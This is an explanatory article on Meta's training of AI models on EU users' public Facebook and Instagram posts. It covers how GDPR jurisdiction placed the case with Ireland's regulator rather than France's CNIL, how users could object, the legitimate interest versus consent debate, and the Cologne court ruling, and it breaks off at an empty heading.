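# The CNIL and Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram data to train AI

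## What did Meta plan, and who could decide whether it was lawful?

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, trains its artificial intelligence (AI) models partly on what its users publish. Since 27 May 2025, this has included public posts and comments by adults in the European Union (EU). Meta notified these people and offered them a form for objecting, but did not ask for their consent. France's data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), had to explain the change to French users, but it could not rule on the plan by itself. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the supervision of Meta because the company has its EU headquarters in Ireland.

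These models are mainly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions or write on request. Meta's models, called Llama, power Meta AI, the chat assistant in the company's apps.

### What Meta wanted to use

Stefano Fratta, a director in Meta's privacy policy team, set out the first version of the plan on 10 June 2024 in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024). Meta would train on public posts, public comments, and public photos with their captions, all from people over 18. It expected to add conversations with its AI features later. In April 2025, Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would also train on the questions and queries that people put to Meta AI.

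It was not always clear whether Meta would use comments. In its complaint to the CNIL, noyb, a Vienna privacy group led by the activist Max Schrems, quoted an Irish press report from May 2024. The report said Meta had told the DPC that it would use posts but not comments. A few weeks later, Fratta's list included comments, and they stayed in the 2025 version.

Meta excluded private messages with friends and family and public data from the accounts of under-18s. Both exclusions have limits. In March 2026 Meta added a note to its announcement saying that it may train on private messages if anyone in the chat shares them with its AI features. One participant can therefore make another's messages available for training. The exclusion of minors applies to their accounts, so as worded it does not cover a photo of a child that a parent has posted publicly. Similarly, AFP reported in Fortune's *European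 users’ public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025) that Meta could go on processing information about users who appear in someone else's public image or whom someone else mentions.

The plan excludes posts that a user shares only with friends, as the DPC (2025) confirmed in a statement six days before training began. Public posts are included however old they are. Malta's data protection authority told users in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (IDPC, 2025) that the plan covered past and future posts, photos and comments, which can mean well over a decade of material for someone who joined Facebook as a student. According to noyb, the plan affected more than 400 million people in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

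Meta said it wanted European data to improve its product. Its April 2025 announcement said that its models needed European material to learn dialects, colloquialisms, "hyper-local knowledge" and how different countries use humour and sarcasm. Fratta had said more bluntly the year before that, without local information, Meta could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience". The company also argued that Google and OpenAI had already trained on European users' data. This doesn't show that the practice is lawful, though it may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment. The argument about product quality carries more legal weight, since a company that relies on its own interests has to say what they are. noyb objected in 2024 that Meta had named a technology, "artificial intelligence technology", but no definite purpose for it.

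### From the first notice to the start of training

Meta informed the DPC of the plan in March 2024. From 22 May it sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails, by Fratta's count, ahead of a new privacy policy. ABC News reported in *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data* that the policy was due to take effect on 26 June and that noyb had complained to eleven national authorities. The complaint to the CNIL dates from 6 June.

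Meta paused the plan on 14 June 2024. The DPC (2024) welcomed the pause as a "decision by Meta" that followed "intensive engagement" between the two. But in an update to Fratta's post the same day, Meta said it was disappointed by a request from the DPC, which had acted on behalf of the other European authorities.

In September 2024 the DPC requested an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities agree common positions and settle disputes. The board delivered it in December. Meta later said that the opinion had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". The DPC said that it set out general criteria for authorities to apply when they assess AI models. The DPC's description is more accurate, because the board answered general questions and did not examine Meta's case.

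Meta announced on 14 April 2025 that it would go ahead with the training, and began notifying users that week. Training was to start on 27 May, and Wery (2025), in *A partir d'aujourd'hui, Meta entraîne son IA avec vos données publiques*, reported that day that it had started.

### Personal data, consent and objection

The GDPR applies only to personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A Facebook post normally appears beside its author's name and picture, and it often concerns other people too. A public post still relates to those people, and the definition has no exception for published information. The Maltese authority therefore wrote that training on such posts would "invariably involve" personal data.

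The GDPR applies to the training because collecting posts and training a model on them is a use of personal data, whatever the model retains afterwards. Meta accepts this in practice, since it claims a ground under the GDPR for doing it. Meta has stressed that a trained model is "not a database of each person's information" and that in training it looks for patterns rather than individuals, but these points concern what the finished model contains.

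Such a ground is called a legal basis. Any use of personal data needs at least one of the six in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the organisation or a third party. The dispute over Meta's training concerns only consent and legitimate interests.

Consent is an opt-in. The person must agree freely, for a specific purpose and by a clear act, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. Meta chose legitimate interest, which works as an opt-out. The company does not need people's agreement, but it must pass a three-part test that weighs its interest against their rights, and they have a right to object under Article 21.

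In practice, consent and legitimate interest differ in how they treat users who do nothing, whether because they never open the notification or because they do not understand it. If Meta needed consent, these users' posts would stay out of the training data, but under legitimate interest they go in. This is why noyb demanded an opt-in, while Fratta presented the notice and the form as a sufficient choice. It is also why regulators became involved in the design of the objection form.

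People gave Meta their posts so that a social network could display them, and training a language model is a different purpose. When a company wants to reuse data this way without new consent, the GDPR also provides for a compatibility test, which considers, among other things, how closely the new purpose relates to the old one and how the reuse may affect the people concerned. Meta updated its compatibility and legitimate interest assessments before training began in 2025.

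Bloomberg Law's *Meta, LinkedIn Capitalize on Legal Window to Mine EU User Data* (2025) described LinkedIn as relying on the same legal basis as Meta. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI* (Bada, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the EU's governments want the GDPR to explicitly permit AI training without consent, with a narrower right to object. That is still a proposal, and the rules above applied to Meta's plan.

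### Why the file went to Dublin

Meta has users in every EU country, and each country has its own data protection authority. The GDPR assigns cross-border cases to a lead authority, the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment, so that companies don't face some thirty parallel investigations and possibly conflicting results. Meta's lead authority is the DPC.

Article 60 obliges the lead authority to work with the other authorities concerned and to try to reach a consensus with them (EDPB, 2025). In a formal case, the DPC investigates and sends the others a draft decision. They have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If the DPC does not accept an objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB, whose decision binds the DPC. The company can then go to court. In February 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) held that WhatsApp could challenge an EDPB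 decision directly before the EU's judges. People who think that Meta has infringed their rights can also sue it in a national court without waiting for any authority.

Those procedures all require a draft decision. In 2024 and 2025 the DPC instead reviewed Meta's proposals before training began, gathered feedback from the other authorities and made recommendations. noyb had criticised this approach in its complaint, arguing that the GDPR encourages authorities to make companies aware of their duties but does not provide for prior "agreements" with the regulator that will probably have to judge the case later. The objection has some force. Advance advice can prevent harm that a fine years later would not undo, but it leaves other authorities without a draft they can formally object to.

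The CNIL keeps several tasks under this system. It can inform the public, and it has published a guide on how to object to the main AI services reusing one's data. According to the University of Lausanne's page *Artificial Intelligence and privacy*, the guide takes no position on whether the practices comply with the GDPR. The CNIL also receives complaints from people in France, but the lead authority investigates those that are cross-border. If the authorities reject such a complaint, the CNIL issues the rejection so that the complainant can contest it in a French court. The CNIL can also comment informally on the DPC's work, then formally object once there is a draft decision.

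An authority other than the DPC can act alone against Meta only in urgent cases. Article 66 lets it take provisional measures on its own territory, for up to three months, when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. It can then ask the EDPB for a lasting decision. Norway's authority used this route in 2023 against Meta's targeted advertising, and the EDPB then required the DPC to impose a ban across the EEA.

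noyb asked the CNIL to use it in June 2024. Its main argument was that training is irreversible: once a model has learned from someone's data, Meta could not make it forget them. The pause removed the immediate deadline. In its record of the case, noyb (2024) noted on 21 June that there would be no urgency procedure for that reason, and that the complaint remained under investigation.

An EU regulation of 26 November 2025 will change some of these arrangements from April 2027. It revises the procedure for cross-border complaints, including the position of complainants and how authorities cooperate, but does not cover the events of 2024 and 2025.

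### The CNIL and its president

France created the CNIL by a law of 6 January 1978, four decades before the GDPR applied. It is an independent administrative authority that advises the government and organisations, informs the public, handles complaints, carries out inspections and imposes penalties. CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) lists 303 staff, a budget of €30.2 million and 20,150 complaints received in 2025. The CNIL's AI department, created in 2023, has six people.

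The CNIL can fine large technology companies heavily where it has its own jurisdiction. In September 2025 it fined Google €325 million for breaking the rules on cookies, the small files that websites place on a user's device. Those rules are separate from the GDPR and fall outside the lead authority system. The CNIL's restricted role in the Meta case therefore has little to do with the size of the fines it can impose.

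A college of 18 members directs the CNIL. Six come from France's highest courts, four from Parliament, two from the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, and one from the commission on access to administrative documents. The other five are qualified experts. The college meets once a week to adopt guidelines, opinions on draft laws, and recommendations, including those on AI.

Marie-Laure Denis has been president of the CNIL since February 2019. She is a member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. As president, she sets the college's agenda, leads its discussions, and can give an organisation formal notice to comply with the law. She does not decide on fines. That power lies mainly with a separate panel of five college members and a chair, who cannot be the CNIL's president. Philippe-Pierre Cabourdin, a judge at the Court of Auditors, chairs the panel.

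The president of the CNIL also holds France's seat on the EDPB, which consists of the heads of the national authorities or their representatives. If a dispute over a DPC decision on Meta reached the board, France would have one vote among those of all the member states.

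## What did the CNIL tell users, and what does an objection achieve?

Within days of Meta's announcement of 14 April 2025, the CNIL told people in France how to keep their posts out of the training. The French, Dutch, German and Belgian authorities published online guides for Facebook and Instagram users between 15 and 25 April, according to Agence Europe's *Several European data protection authorities are concerned*. This gave users at least a month to act before training began on 27 May.

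The 16 October 2025 edition of the CNIL's guide, which UNIL describes, covers Meta as well as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Le Chat, Claude, LinkedIn and WhatsApp. It shows which menus to open and which options to switch off. ChatGPT users untick one option in the settings. For Meta, the CNIL directs people to forms, including one for people without an account. The guide takes no position on compliance with the GDPR, so listing a form does not mean that the CNIL endorses it.

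### What Article 21 requires and what Meta accepts

Under Article 21, people can object at any time to a use of their data that rests on legitimate interest, but they have to give grounds relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. The person can ask the company to suspend the use while it considers the objection. The right is unconditional only for direct marketing, where people don't have to give a reason and the company must stop.

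If Meta applied the ordinary rule, a user might have to explain that her old posts mention an illness, or that a former partner is harassing her, and Meta could weigh that against its own needs. Meta would probably struggle to justify refusing many of these objections, because it could hardly show a compelling need for one person's posts when hundreds of millions of other people supply theirs. But the user would still have to make her case and wait for an answer.

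Meta does not ask for this. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025), Hamburg's data protection authority told users that the box for reasons on the form is optional and that an objection takes effect once Meta has confirmed it. Meta therefore treats objections to AI training much as the GDPR treats objections to direct marketing.

The CNIL recommends this kind of opt-out to AI developers in general. In *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (CNIL, 2026), it lists a "discretionary and prior right of objection" among the extra safeguards developers can offer. This right lets people object without giving reasons and before the developer uses their data. The CNIL suggests a simple checkbox that is easy to find, and says that people who object must be able to keep using the service as before. It also gives the example of a social network that puts a notice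 on its homepage with a direct link to the opt-out. Meta's opt-out has no checkbox, but people can object without giving reasons, and in 2025 they could do so before training started.

### The forms

Sortiraparis' *Facebook, Instagram... Meta collects your data for AI as of May 27* (2025) explained how to object in the apps. The user opens the menu on their profile, goes to the Privacy Center and taps the word "object" in Meta's message about AI. They then enter the account's email address and send the form. Meta confirms with a pop-up message and an email, according to The Star's *Last chance to stop Instagram training Meta's AI with your data* (2025). One objection covers all the accounts a person has linked in Meta's Accounts Centre, but each unlinked account needs its own. Anyone who objected in 2024 and received a confirmation does not have to object again, according to HmbBfDI.

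Users can also restrict who sees their posts, since Meta says it trains only on public ones. This requires no form, and it also protects posts from other companies that collect public web pages. However, it is little help to an artist or shopkeeper who uses Instagram to reach strangers, and it cannot undo past training.

In its June 2024 complaint to the CNIL, noyb accused Meta of discouraging objections through "dark patterns", meaning design choices that steer people away from an option. It cited a misleading email, links that got in the user's way and a misleading objection form. Meta revised the form before the 2025 launch, following recommendations from the DPC. It did not answer noyb point by point, but in its April 2025 announcement, quoted by DailyAI, it said that it had made the form "easy to find, read, and use" and would honour all objections, old and new. noyb also wanted an opt-in,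 which changes to an objection form could not provide.

The form was still open in October 2026. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, followed two Instagram users who had posted walkthroughs and had both received emails from Meta approving their objections. Cole could not repeat this with her own American accounts. Connecting through London and then Belgium, she found the option to object in her privacy settings, but when she clicked it, Meta told her the form was only available in certain regions. She suspected that Meta goes by where a person created the account. If so, someone who opened an account in the United States and later moved to Lyon might have trouble using the form, although the GDPR protects people in the EU wherever they signed up. They could still write to Meta, because Article 21 does not require anyone to use a particular form.

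### One user, two dates

Suppose a woman in France has posted publicly on Facebook since 2010. She could have objected on 20 May 2025, a week before training began, or waited until October.

| | She objects on 20 May 2025 | She objects in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts from 2010 to May 2025 | Meta leaves them out | Meta may already have trained on them; authorities differ on whether it may use them again |
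| Public posts from 27 May to October 2025 | Meta leaves them out | Meta may already have trained on them |
| Public posts after October 2025 | Meta leaves them out | Meta leaves them out |
| A model that Meta trained over the summer | Meta did not use her posts for it | The effect of her posts remains |
| A friend's public photo of her | Her objection does not cover it | Her objection does not cover it |

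The authorities' advice on timing seems contradictory. Malta's authority, the IDPC, called it "imperative" to object before the end of May to protect past data. Hamburg's authority had warned in April that people who wanted to object ["must act quickly"](HmbBfDI). *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data* (2025), a notice on Iceland's government portal, Ísland.is, used the same words. But on 27 May, Hamburg told users that they could object "at any time". The CNIL took the same view, according to Nation AI, a chatbot vendor that writes guides on the subject.

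Most of this advice is consistent. The GDPR sets no deadline for objecting, so Sortiraparis was wrong to tell readers that it would be "too late" after 27 May. But only an objection before that date could guarantee that Meta never trained on a person's old posts.

Data protection authorities disagree about what happens to old posts after a late objection. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Italy's authority, the Garante, told users that a late objection would affect only what they published afterwards, not what was already online. Hamburg's authority wrote that a late objection is effective for future training, and did not exclude old posts.

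Hamburg's reading fits Article 21 better, because the article requires the company to stop using the person's data and makes no distinction by date of publication. Meta also keeps training new models. Putting a post from 2012 into a training run in 2026 would be a new use of it, which an objection from October 2025 should prevent. To comply, Meta would have to remove the woman's posts from any training dataset it had already compiled, and she has no practical way to check whether it has. Nation AI's *Objecting to the use of your WhatsApp data to train Meta’s AI* points out that Meta has been less clear about what it does with such datasets.

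### A model that has already learned from the posts

During training, a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the billions of numbers that make up the model to improve the model's predictions. A single post slightly changes many of these numbers and is not stored in one place where an engineer could delete it. Hamburg's authority therefore told users that training data becomes an irrevocable part of the model. Meta could train a new model without the post, but doing so is expensive and would leave the old model unchanged. The IDPC warned that this may conflict with the right to erasure in Article 17.

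The CNIL had addressed the problem two months before Meta's announcement, in general recommendations for AI developers. According to *AI and GDPR* (CNIL, 2025), published on 7 February, people's rights over a model depend first on whether it contains personal data. The GDPR does not apply to models that are anonymous. Others, including large language models, may have memorised details about people. If so, those people keep their rights of access, correction, objection and erasure over the model as well as the training data.

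The CNIL accepts limits on these rights. Cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty may justify a developer's refusal. When a developer must comply, the CNIL will consider what solutions are reasonable and may be flexible about deadlines. In return, it asks developers to try to make their models anonymous where this does not defeat the purpose, and to find ways to prevent models from disclosing confidential data.

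If Meta's chatbot gave out a phone number that the woman had posted in 2014, she could ask Meta to fix this. Under the CNIL's approach, a filter that blocks the number might be enough, without retraining the model. She would have a much weaker case if she only wanted her posts to have no influence on a model that never reveals anything about her.

For this reason, much of the CNIL's advice concerns what developers do before and between training runs. In its guidance on legitimate interest, the CNIL suggests leaving a reasonable delay between collecting data and training on it, especially where people would find it difficult to exercise their rights over the finished model. It also suggests retraining periodically, so that a developer who still holds the training data can take account of objections received since the last run. The CNIL does not specify how long a reasonable delay is. Meta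 left six weeks between its announcement and the start of training, which gave people who rarely open Facebook little time to object.

Companies often replace their models, so periodic retraining would give a late objection some value. Retraining helps less when other people can download and keep a model, as they can with Llama. The CNIL recommends that developers of open models use their licence terms to extend objections to later systems. It also recommends that they encourage users to delete old versions or replace them with the latest one, but neither measure guarantees that every old copy will be deleted.

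### Other people's posts about you

An objection covers only the user's own posts, so Hamburg's data protection authority suggested that users ask friends who have posted public photos of them to object too or delete the photos.

The law firm Goodwin (2025) described a second form, open to people without a Meta account and to anyone who wants to object to what others have shared about them. It takes more work to complete. Applicants have to explain which data they mean and why they object, according to Sortiraparis, and HmbBfDI noted that Meta wants supporting documents. The form also covers personal data that Meta has collected from the public web or licensed from other companies.

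Meta has some reason to ask for details here. It can easily find everything an account has published, but it has little to search by when a photo has no name or tag. Searching by face would mean processing biometric data, which the GDPR restricts more tightly than ordinary personal data. But people can only identify photos they know about, and someone who has never joined Facebook may not know that a cousin's holiday album is public.

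Such people are also the least likely to hear about the training. Meta notified its users, but it cannot reach everyone else through an account. Under the CNIL's February 2025 recommendations, a developer that relies on third-party data and cannot contact people directly may in certain cases publish general information on its website instead. In its summary of the consultation on the recommendations, the CNIL (2025) added that a developer with only a few sources generally has to identify them precisely. People outside Meta's networks still have to look for the information themselves, and may be more likely to find the form through the CNIL's guide than through Meta.

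### WhatsApp and conversations with Meta AI

The CNIL told users in spring 2025 that WhatsApp was not affected for the moment, Sortiraparis reported. That was broadly true of private messages between people, but it could mislead anyone who messages Meta AI inside WhatsApp. In a notice republished by Privacy-Web, the Dutch data protection authority warned that Meta does train on those messages and that there seemed to be no way to object.

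Hamburg's authority wrote the same about conversations with the chatbot on WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. People who have objected can keep using Meta AI, but Meta may still train on what they type into it. According to Nation AI, the CNIL later specified that the objection form does not cover the data of people who use Meta AI on WhatsApp.

People may have the right to object even though there is no form for doing so. If Meta also relies on legitimate interest for these conversations, Article 21 applies to them, and Meta has to consider any objection it receives by letter or email. The safest course is not to tell the chatbot anything one would not want Meta to train on.

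### Muse Image and the new business terms

In July 2026, Meta's image generator Muse Image raised a different problem. Clubic's *Comment empêcher l’IA de Meta d’utiliser vos photos Instagram ?* (2026) reported that users could make new images from photos on other people's public Instagram accounts. Meta did not notify the people whose photos were used. It automatically excluded private accounts and those of under-18s, but anyone else who wanted to opt out had to switch the feature off in Instagram's sharing settings.

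This setting is separate from the objection form, which concerns Meta's use of photos to train its models. With Muse Image, another user gives a finished model a particular photo and asks for a new version of it, which can happen whether or not Meta trained on that photo. A person who wants to prevent both uses has to submit the form and change the setting.

Meta's new terms for business accounts caused further confusion in October 2026. They let Meta use content from websites that businesses had connected to their accounts, and initially listed AI training among the purposes. Cole reported that after protests, Meta postponed the terms from 30 October to 20 November, deleted the word "train" and limited the use to advertising and business products. The right to object is of limited help here because the GDPR protects individuals, not companies. An illustrator who trades under her own name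 could object to the use of personal data on her website, but a limited company could not object on its own behalf.

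## Can Meta rely on legitimate interest instead of consent?

An opt-out is enough only if legitimate interest is a valid legal basis for the training; otherwise, Meta needed consent. The CNIL's general guidance lets AI developers rely on legitimate interest under certain conditions, and a court in Cologne accepted Meta's use of it in May 2025 after a quick review. Meta's case is weakest for old posts, because people could not have expected anyone to train a chatbot on them when they published them.

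### The three-part test

To rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), a company must have such an interest and need the personal data to pursue it, and people's interests and fundamental rights must not outweigh the company's. The EDPB (2024) addressed how this test applies to AI development in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024. The CNIL completed its own guidance on the subject in June 2025, a few weeks after Meta had started training.

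The first part of the test is easy to pass. The interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real rather than speculative. The CNIL and the EDPB both give the example of developing a chatbot that assists users. A commercial interest can qualify, as the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed in October 2024. Developers of general-purpose models often don't know every future use, so the CNIL recommends that they at least say whether their aim is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for internal or external use.

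Using personal data is necessary only if it helps to achieve the developer's aim and no less intrusive method would do so. The EDPB concludes that using personal data is unnecessary if the developer could achieve its purpose with a model that involves none. The CNIL accepts that training may require very large datasets, but it expects developers to select their data and to prefer techniques that need less personal data for a similar result.

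The third part weighs the benefits of the training against its effects on people. According to the CNIL, an interest that the wider public shares weighs more than a purely commercial one, and a precise interest weighs more than a broad one such as "providing new services to its users". The CNIL weighs these benefits against the risk that a model will reveal personal details or make false statements about someone, and against the difficulty of exercising one's rights over a trained model. The sensitivity of the data and the presence of children also matter.

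Safeguards can tip this balance, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR requires. The EDPB's examples include replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, letting people report outputs that reproduce their data, and letting them opt out without giving a reason.

The balance also depends on what people could reasonably expect "at the time and in the context of the collection" of their data, as the GDPR's preamble puts it. The EDPB tells authorities to consider whether the data was public, the person's relationship with the company, the type of service and its privacy settings. A company cannot create an expectation just by mentioning AI training in its privacy policy.

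Large platforms may need consent even if they pass the legitimate interest test. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the biggest platforms, requires consent for certain ways of combining personal data or using it across services. The CNIL warns that building a training dataset may involve one of these practices.

### The CNIL's answers to its consultation

The CNIL opened a consultation on its draft guidance on 10 June 2024. Its *Synthèse des contributions* (2025) reports 62 contributions, including 28 from private companies and three from civil society associations. Some contributors stressed that the GDPR does not rank consent above legitimate interest. Civil society representatives objected to legitimate interest as the default and argued that developers could train their models on data from people who had consented.

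The CNIL answered that no legal basis ranks above another. Developers can rely on legitimate interest if they put strong safeguards in place, but they need consent if they cannot pass the legitimate interest test or if another law, such as the DMA, requires it. A developer that reuses data for a new purpose must either obtain consent or carry out a compatibility test. Some contributors thought the scale of AI training meant it could never pass the balancing test. The CNIL declined to draw a general conclusion and said that each case depends on its circumstances.

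On old data, contributors argued to the CNIL that nobody could have known about this kind of training before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The CNIL responded by adding criteria and examples to its guidance, but it set no cut-off date and did not say how the age of a post should count.

One of the CNIL's examples closely resembles Meta's plan. In it, a social network that runs an online forum trains a chatbot on posts that users have clearly made public, leaves out private conversations, and puts an opt-out link on its homepage. The CNIL says such a network will generally pass the balancing test.

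Meta can point to similar safeguards, but its purpose is broader. The chatbot in the example helps people search a forum that exists to make discussions freely accessible. Meta trains general-purpose models, some of which other people can download and adapt. The CNIL's guidance does not name Meta or rule on its plan.

### An Instagram caption from 2014

Suppose a 25-year-old woman in Brest posted a public photo on Instagram in 2014. In the caption, she wrote that her sister Léa was swimming again after an operation. She never objected to Meta using her data to train AI.

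Meta has a legitimate interest in building an assistant that understands how people in Brittany write. It is harder to show that Meta needs the caption. Meta could leave out any single post but not every post, so it is more useful to compare real posts with other kinds of data, such as artificial text or posts from people who consented. A model probably learns more about local speech from real captions than from artificial ones. But Léa's name adds nothing, and Meta could replace it with an invented one without losing the phrasing.

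In the balancing test, it helps Meta that the woman published the caption herself and that anyone could already read it. A model is also unlikely to memorise a sentence that appears only once in its training data. But in 2014 she was sharing a photo on a social network, and she had no reason to expect that its owner would use her words to build a general-purpose language model. Meta's notifications in 2025 gave her a chance to object, but they could not change what she expected when she posted it.

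Her expectations therefore count against Meta, but they are only one factor among several. Meta's position depends on how much the opt-out counts for someone who may never have read the notification, and an authority could reasonably decide either way. The compatibility test is also open to dispute, because the old and new purposes are very different but Meta's safeguards count in its favour.

The caption about Léa's operation also contains health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects as sensitive data. Legitimate interest alone is not enough to use such data. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but Léa did not write the caption. In July 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21), the Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects a dataset as a whole and cannot separate the sensitive data, a single sensitive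 item can make the use of the whole set unlawful, unless an exception applies.

That rule, applied literally, would make it almost impossible to train on social media posts. The CNIL takes a softer approach to web scraping, the automated collection of online data, based on a 2019 ruling about search engines. If a developer does not target sensitive data, its duties extend only as far as its responsibilities and capabilities. It must still do what it can to exclude such data beforehand, and must delete irrelevant sensitive data once it knows about it. Several contributors objected that the Court had taken account of search engines' role in informing the public, a role AI developers do not share. The CNIL kept its position, but its approach was written for scraping and does not automatically extend to a platform that uses its own users' posts.

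### noyb's case for consent

In May 2025, noyb sent Meta a formal demand to stop. Schrems argued that the Court of Justice had already ruled out legitimate interest for targeted advertising in C-252/21, so Meta could hardly rely on it to take all its users' data for AI.

The ruling supports noyb, though it does not settle the matter. As the EDPB notes, the Court accepted that improving a product could in principle be a legitimate interest. But the Court found it "doubtful" that this could outweigh users' rights, given that the processing was large in scale, had a significant impact and was not something users could reasonably expect. Meta's AI training is also on a vast scale, and people did not expect it when they wrote their older posts. But its impact is different, because targeted advertising uses information about a particular person to influence them, while a language model learns general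 patterns from many people's posts.

noyb's second argument concerns necessity. It said that Meta could learn European languages if 10% or more of its users agreed to the training. Ten per cent would be some 40 million people. noyb did not support the figure with any tests, but it is plausible for French or German. It is less convincing for a small language such as Maltese, where a tenth of users might provide little text. People who agree may also write differently from those who don't.

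noyb added that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had built better models than Meta without access to social media data. This is good evidence that developers can build a capable chatbot without Facebook posts, but it says less about local slang and customs, which Meta gave as its reason for wanting them. Other developers have also relied on scraped web pages, often without notifying the people concerned, so their methods are not necessarily less intrusive.

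noyb warned that if a court found the training unlawful, Meta might have to delete the resulting models. It also put potential damages at about €200 billion, assuming €500 for each user. The EDPB does accept that authorities can order a company to delete a model, but only if this is proportionate, and they can consider retraining instead. The damages figure is more speculative, because it assumes that every user would receive compensation.

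Meta gave its reply in court in Cologne, where the German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued it. The company argued that less intrusive data would not work as well, that it needed users' posts to adapt its AI to regional customs, and that its safeguards reduced the effects on users enough to justify the training.

### The Cologne ruling

Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May 2025 for an injunction to stop the training before it began. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day. Its decision concerned only what people had published on Facebook and Instagram, not their conversations with Meta AI.

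The judges accepted that Meta had described its interest precisely enough. Meta wanted an assistant that could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday and draft texts. The judges saw no sufficiently reliable alternative to training on users' posts. The consumer association had argued that Meta must show a need for each individual piece of data, but the judges rejected this because no developer could meet such a requirement.

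In the balancing test, the judges gave weight to the posts already being public and searchable through search engines. Training was a new use of the posts, but it would rarely expose people to new social or professional consequences. Meta had also taken steps to remove identifying details, although nobody claimed this made the data fully anonymous. Users could object or make their posts private, and the judges considered six weeks long enough to decide. They also took into account the EU's stated aim of becoming a world leader in trustworthy AI.

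The court partly agreed with Meta's critics about old posts. It found that users could reasonably expect AI training only for posts published from 26 June 2024, Meta's original start date. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, preferred 27 May 2025. The judges said AI training went far beyond the product improvements users might have expected. They also rejected other companies' web scraping as evidence of what people could legitimately expect.

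The woman's 2014 caption is a decade too old to meet that standard, but the court would still have let Meta use it because she could have objected or hidden it. This is the weakest part of the reasoning, because it makes the legality of using old posts depend on whether the opt-out works. The judges assessed that largely from Meta's own documents and a statement about how the form performed. They also assumed an average user who receives the notice and understands it, but many people with old accounts may have neither received nor understood it.

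The court acknowledged that people like Léa could not protect themselves if the account holder did nothing. The opt-out also did not cover the accounts of schools, nurseries or clubs, which may contain photos of children. The court still considered the intrusion fairly small. Meta told the judges that it would leave data out of future training runs when someone wanted it deleted, so the information would gradually fade from its models. For sensitive data about third parties, the court held that the ban in Article 9 would apply only after the person concerned had asked Meta to remove it, a request that people cannot make if they do not know the post exists.

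The judges also rejected the claim under the DMA. In their view, putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training dataset does not "combine" personal data unless Meta links information about the same person. The consumer association had not relied on a related rule about using data from one service in another, so the court did not decide that point. The CNIL gives this cross-use as its example when it warns that the DMA may require consent.

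The law firm Freshfields (2025) called the decision convincing. Pesch (2025), a law professor, was much more critical in *AI hot mess*. She objected that the judges had not mentioned Llama in the judgment or examined what people could do with a general-purpose model. That matters because researchers have extracted training data from such models, including Llama. She also argued that the GDPR does not allow a company to use sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interest.

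Pesch spoke to two people who had attended the hearing, one of them on the plaintiff's side. They told her that the judges had said Meta's plan would clearly breach the DMA, then reached the opposite conclusion a day later. Pesch accepts that judges may change their minds after a hearing, but her account shows how little time they had for a difficult case.

The ruling has limited force because it came from interim proceedings, in which Meta only had to show that its factual claims were more likely true than not. The judges could not refer questions to the Court of Justice, and said that a court might need to do so in full proceedings. According to heise's *Urgent decision*, the interim judgment is final, but the parties can still bring a full case. The judgment does not bind the CNIL or French courts.

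A Dutch foundation, SOMI, tried again in northern Germany after the training had started. Digital Policy Alert's *Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court rejected emergency application by Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie* records that the court dismissed SOMI's application on 12 August 2025 because the matter was not urgent. SOMI had known about the plan since April and, in the court's view, had waited too long. The decision therefore supports neither side on legitimate interest.

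### The proposed change to the GDPR

The EU may answer this question in the GDPR itself. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on their position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

Their text would add an article allowing companies to rely on legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop and operate AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that many developers already rely on this basis, so the change would mainly remove doubt about whether they may. In *AI* (2026), noyb called the change "digital expropriation" and said it would create massive loopholes.

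The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which, according to Cornelißen, expects to settle its own position in February 2027. In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart.

According to Cornelißen's summary, the new article would still refer to Article 6(1)(f). If that wording survives, companies would probably still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests. The amendment would confirm that AI training can rely on legitimate interest, which the CNIL, the EDPB and the Cologne court already accept. It would not by itself settle whether Meta may use a particular piece of content, such as a caption from 2014.

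## What did the CNIL do with the Irish authority, and what came of it?

The CNIL left the legal assessment of Meta's plan to joint work led by Ireland's DPC. As a result of that work, Meta improved its notices, objection form and technical safeguards before training began. The joint work has not produced a decision on whether the training is lawful. The DPC does not appear to have opened a formal inquiry into the training, so the CNIL has had no draft decision to object to.

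### noyb's complaint

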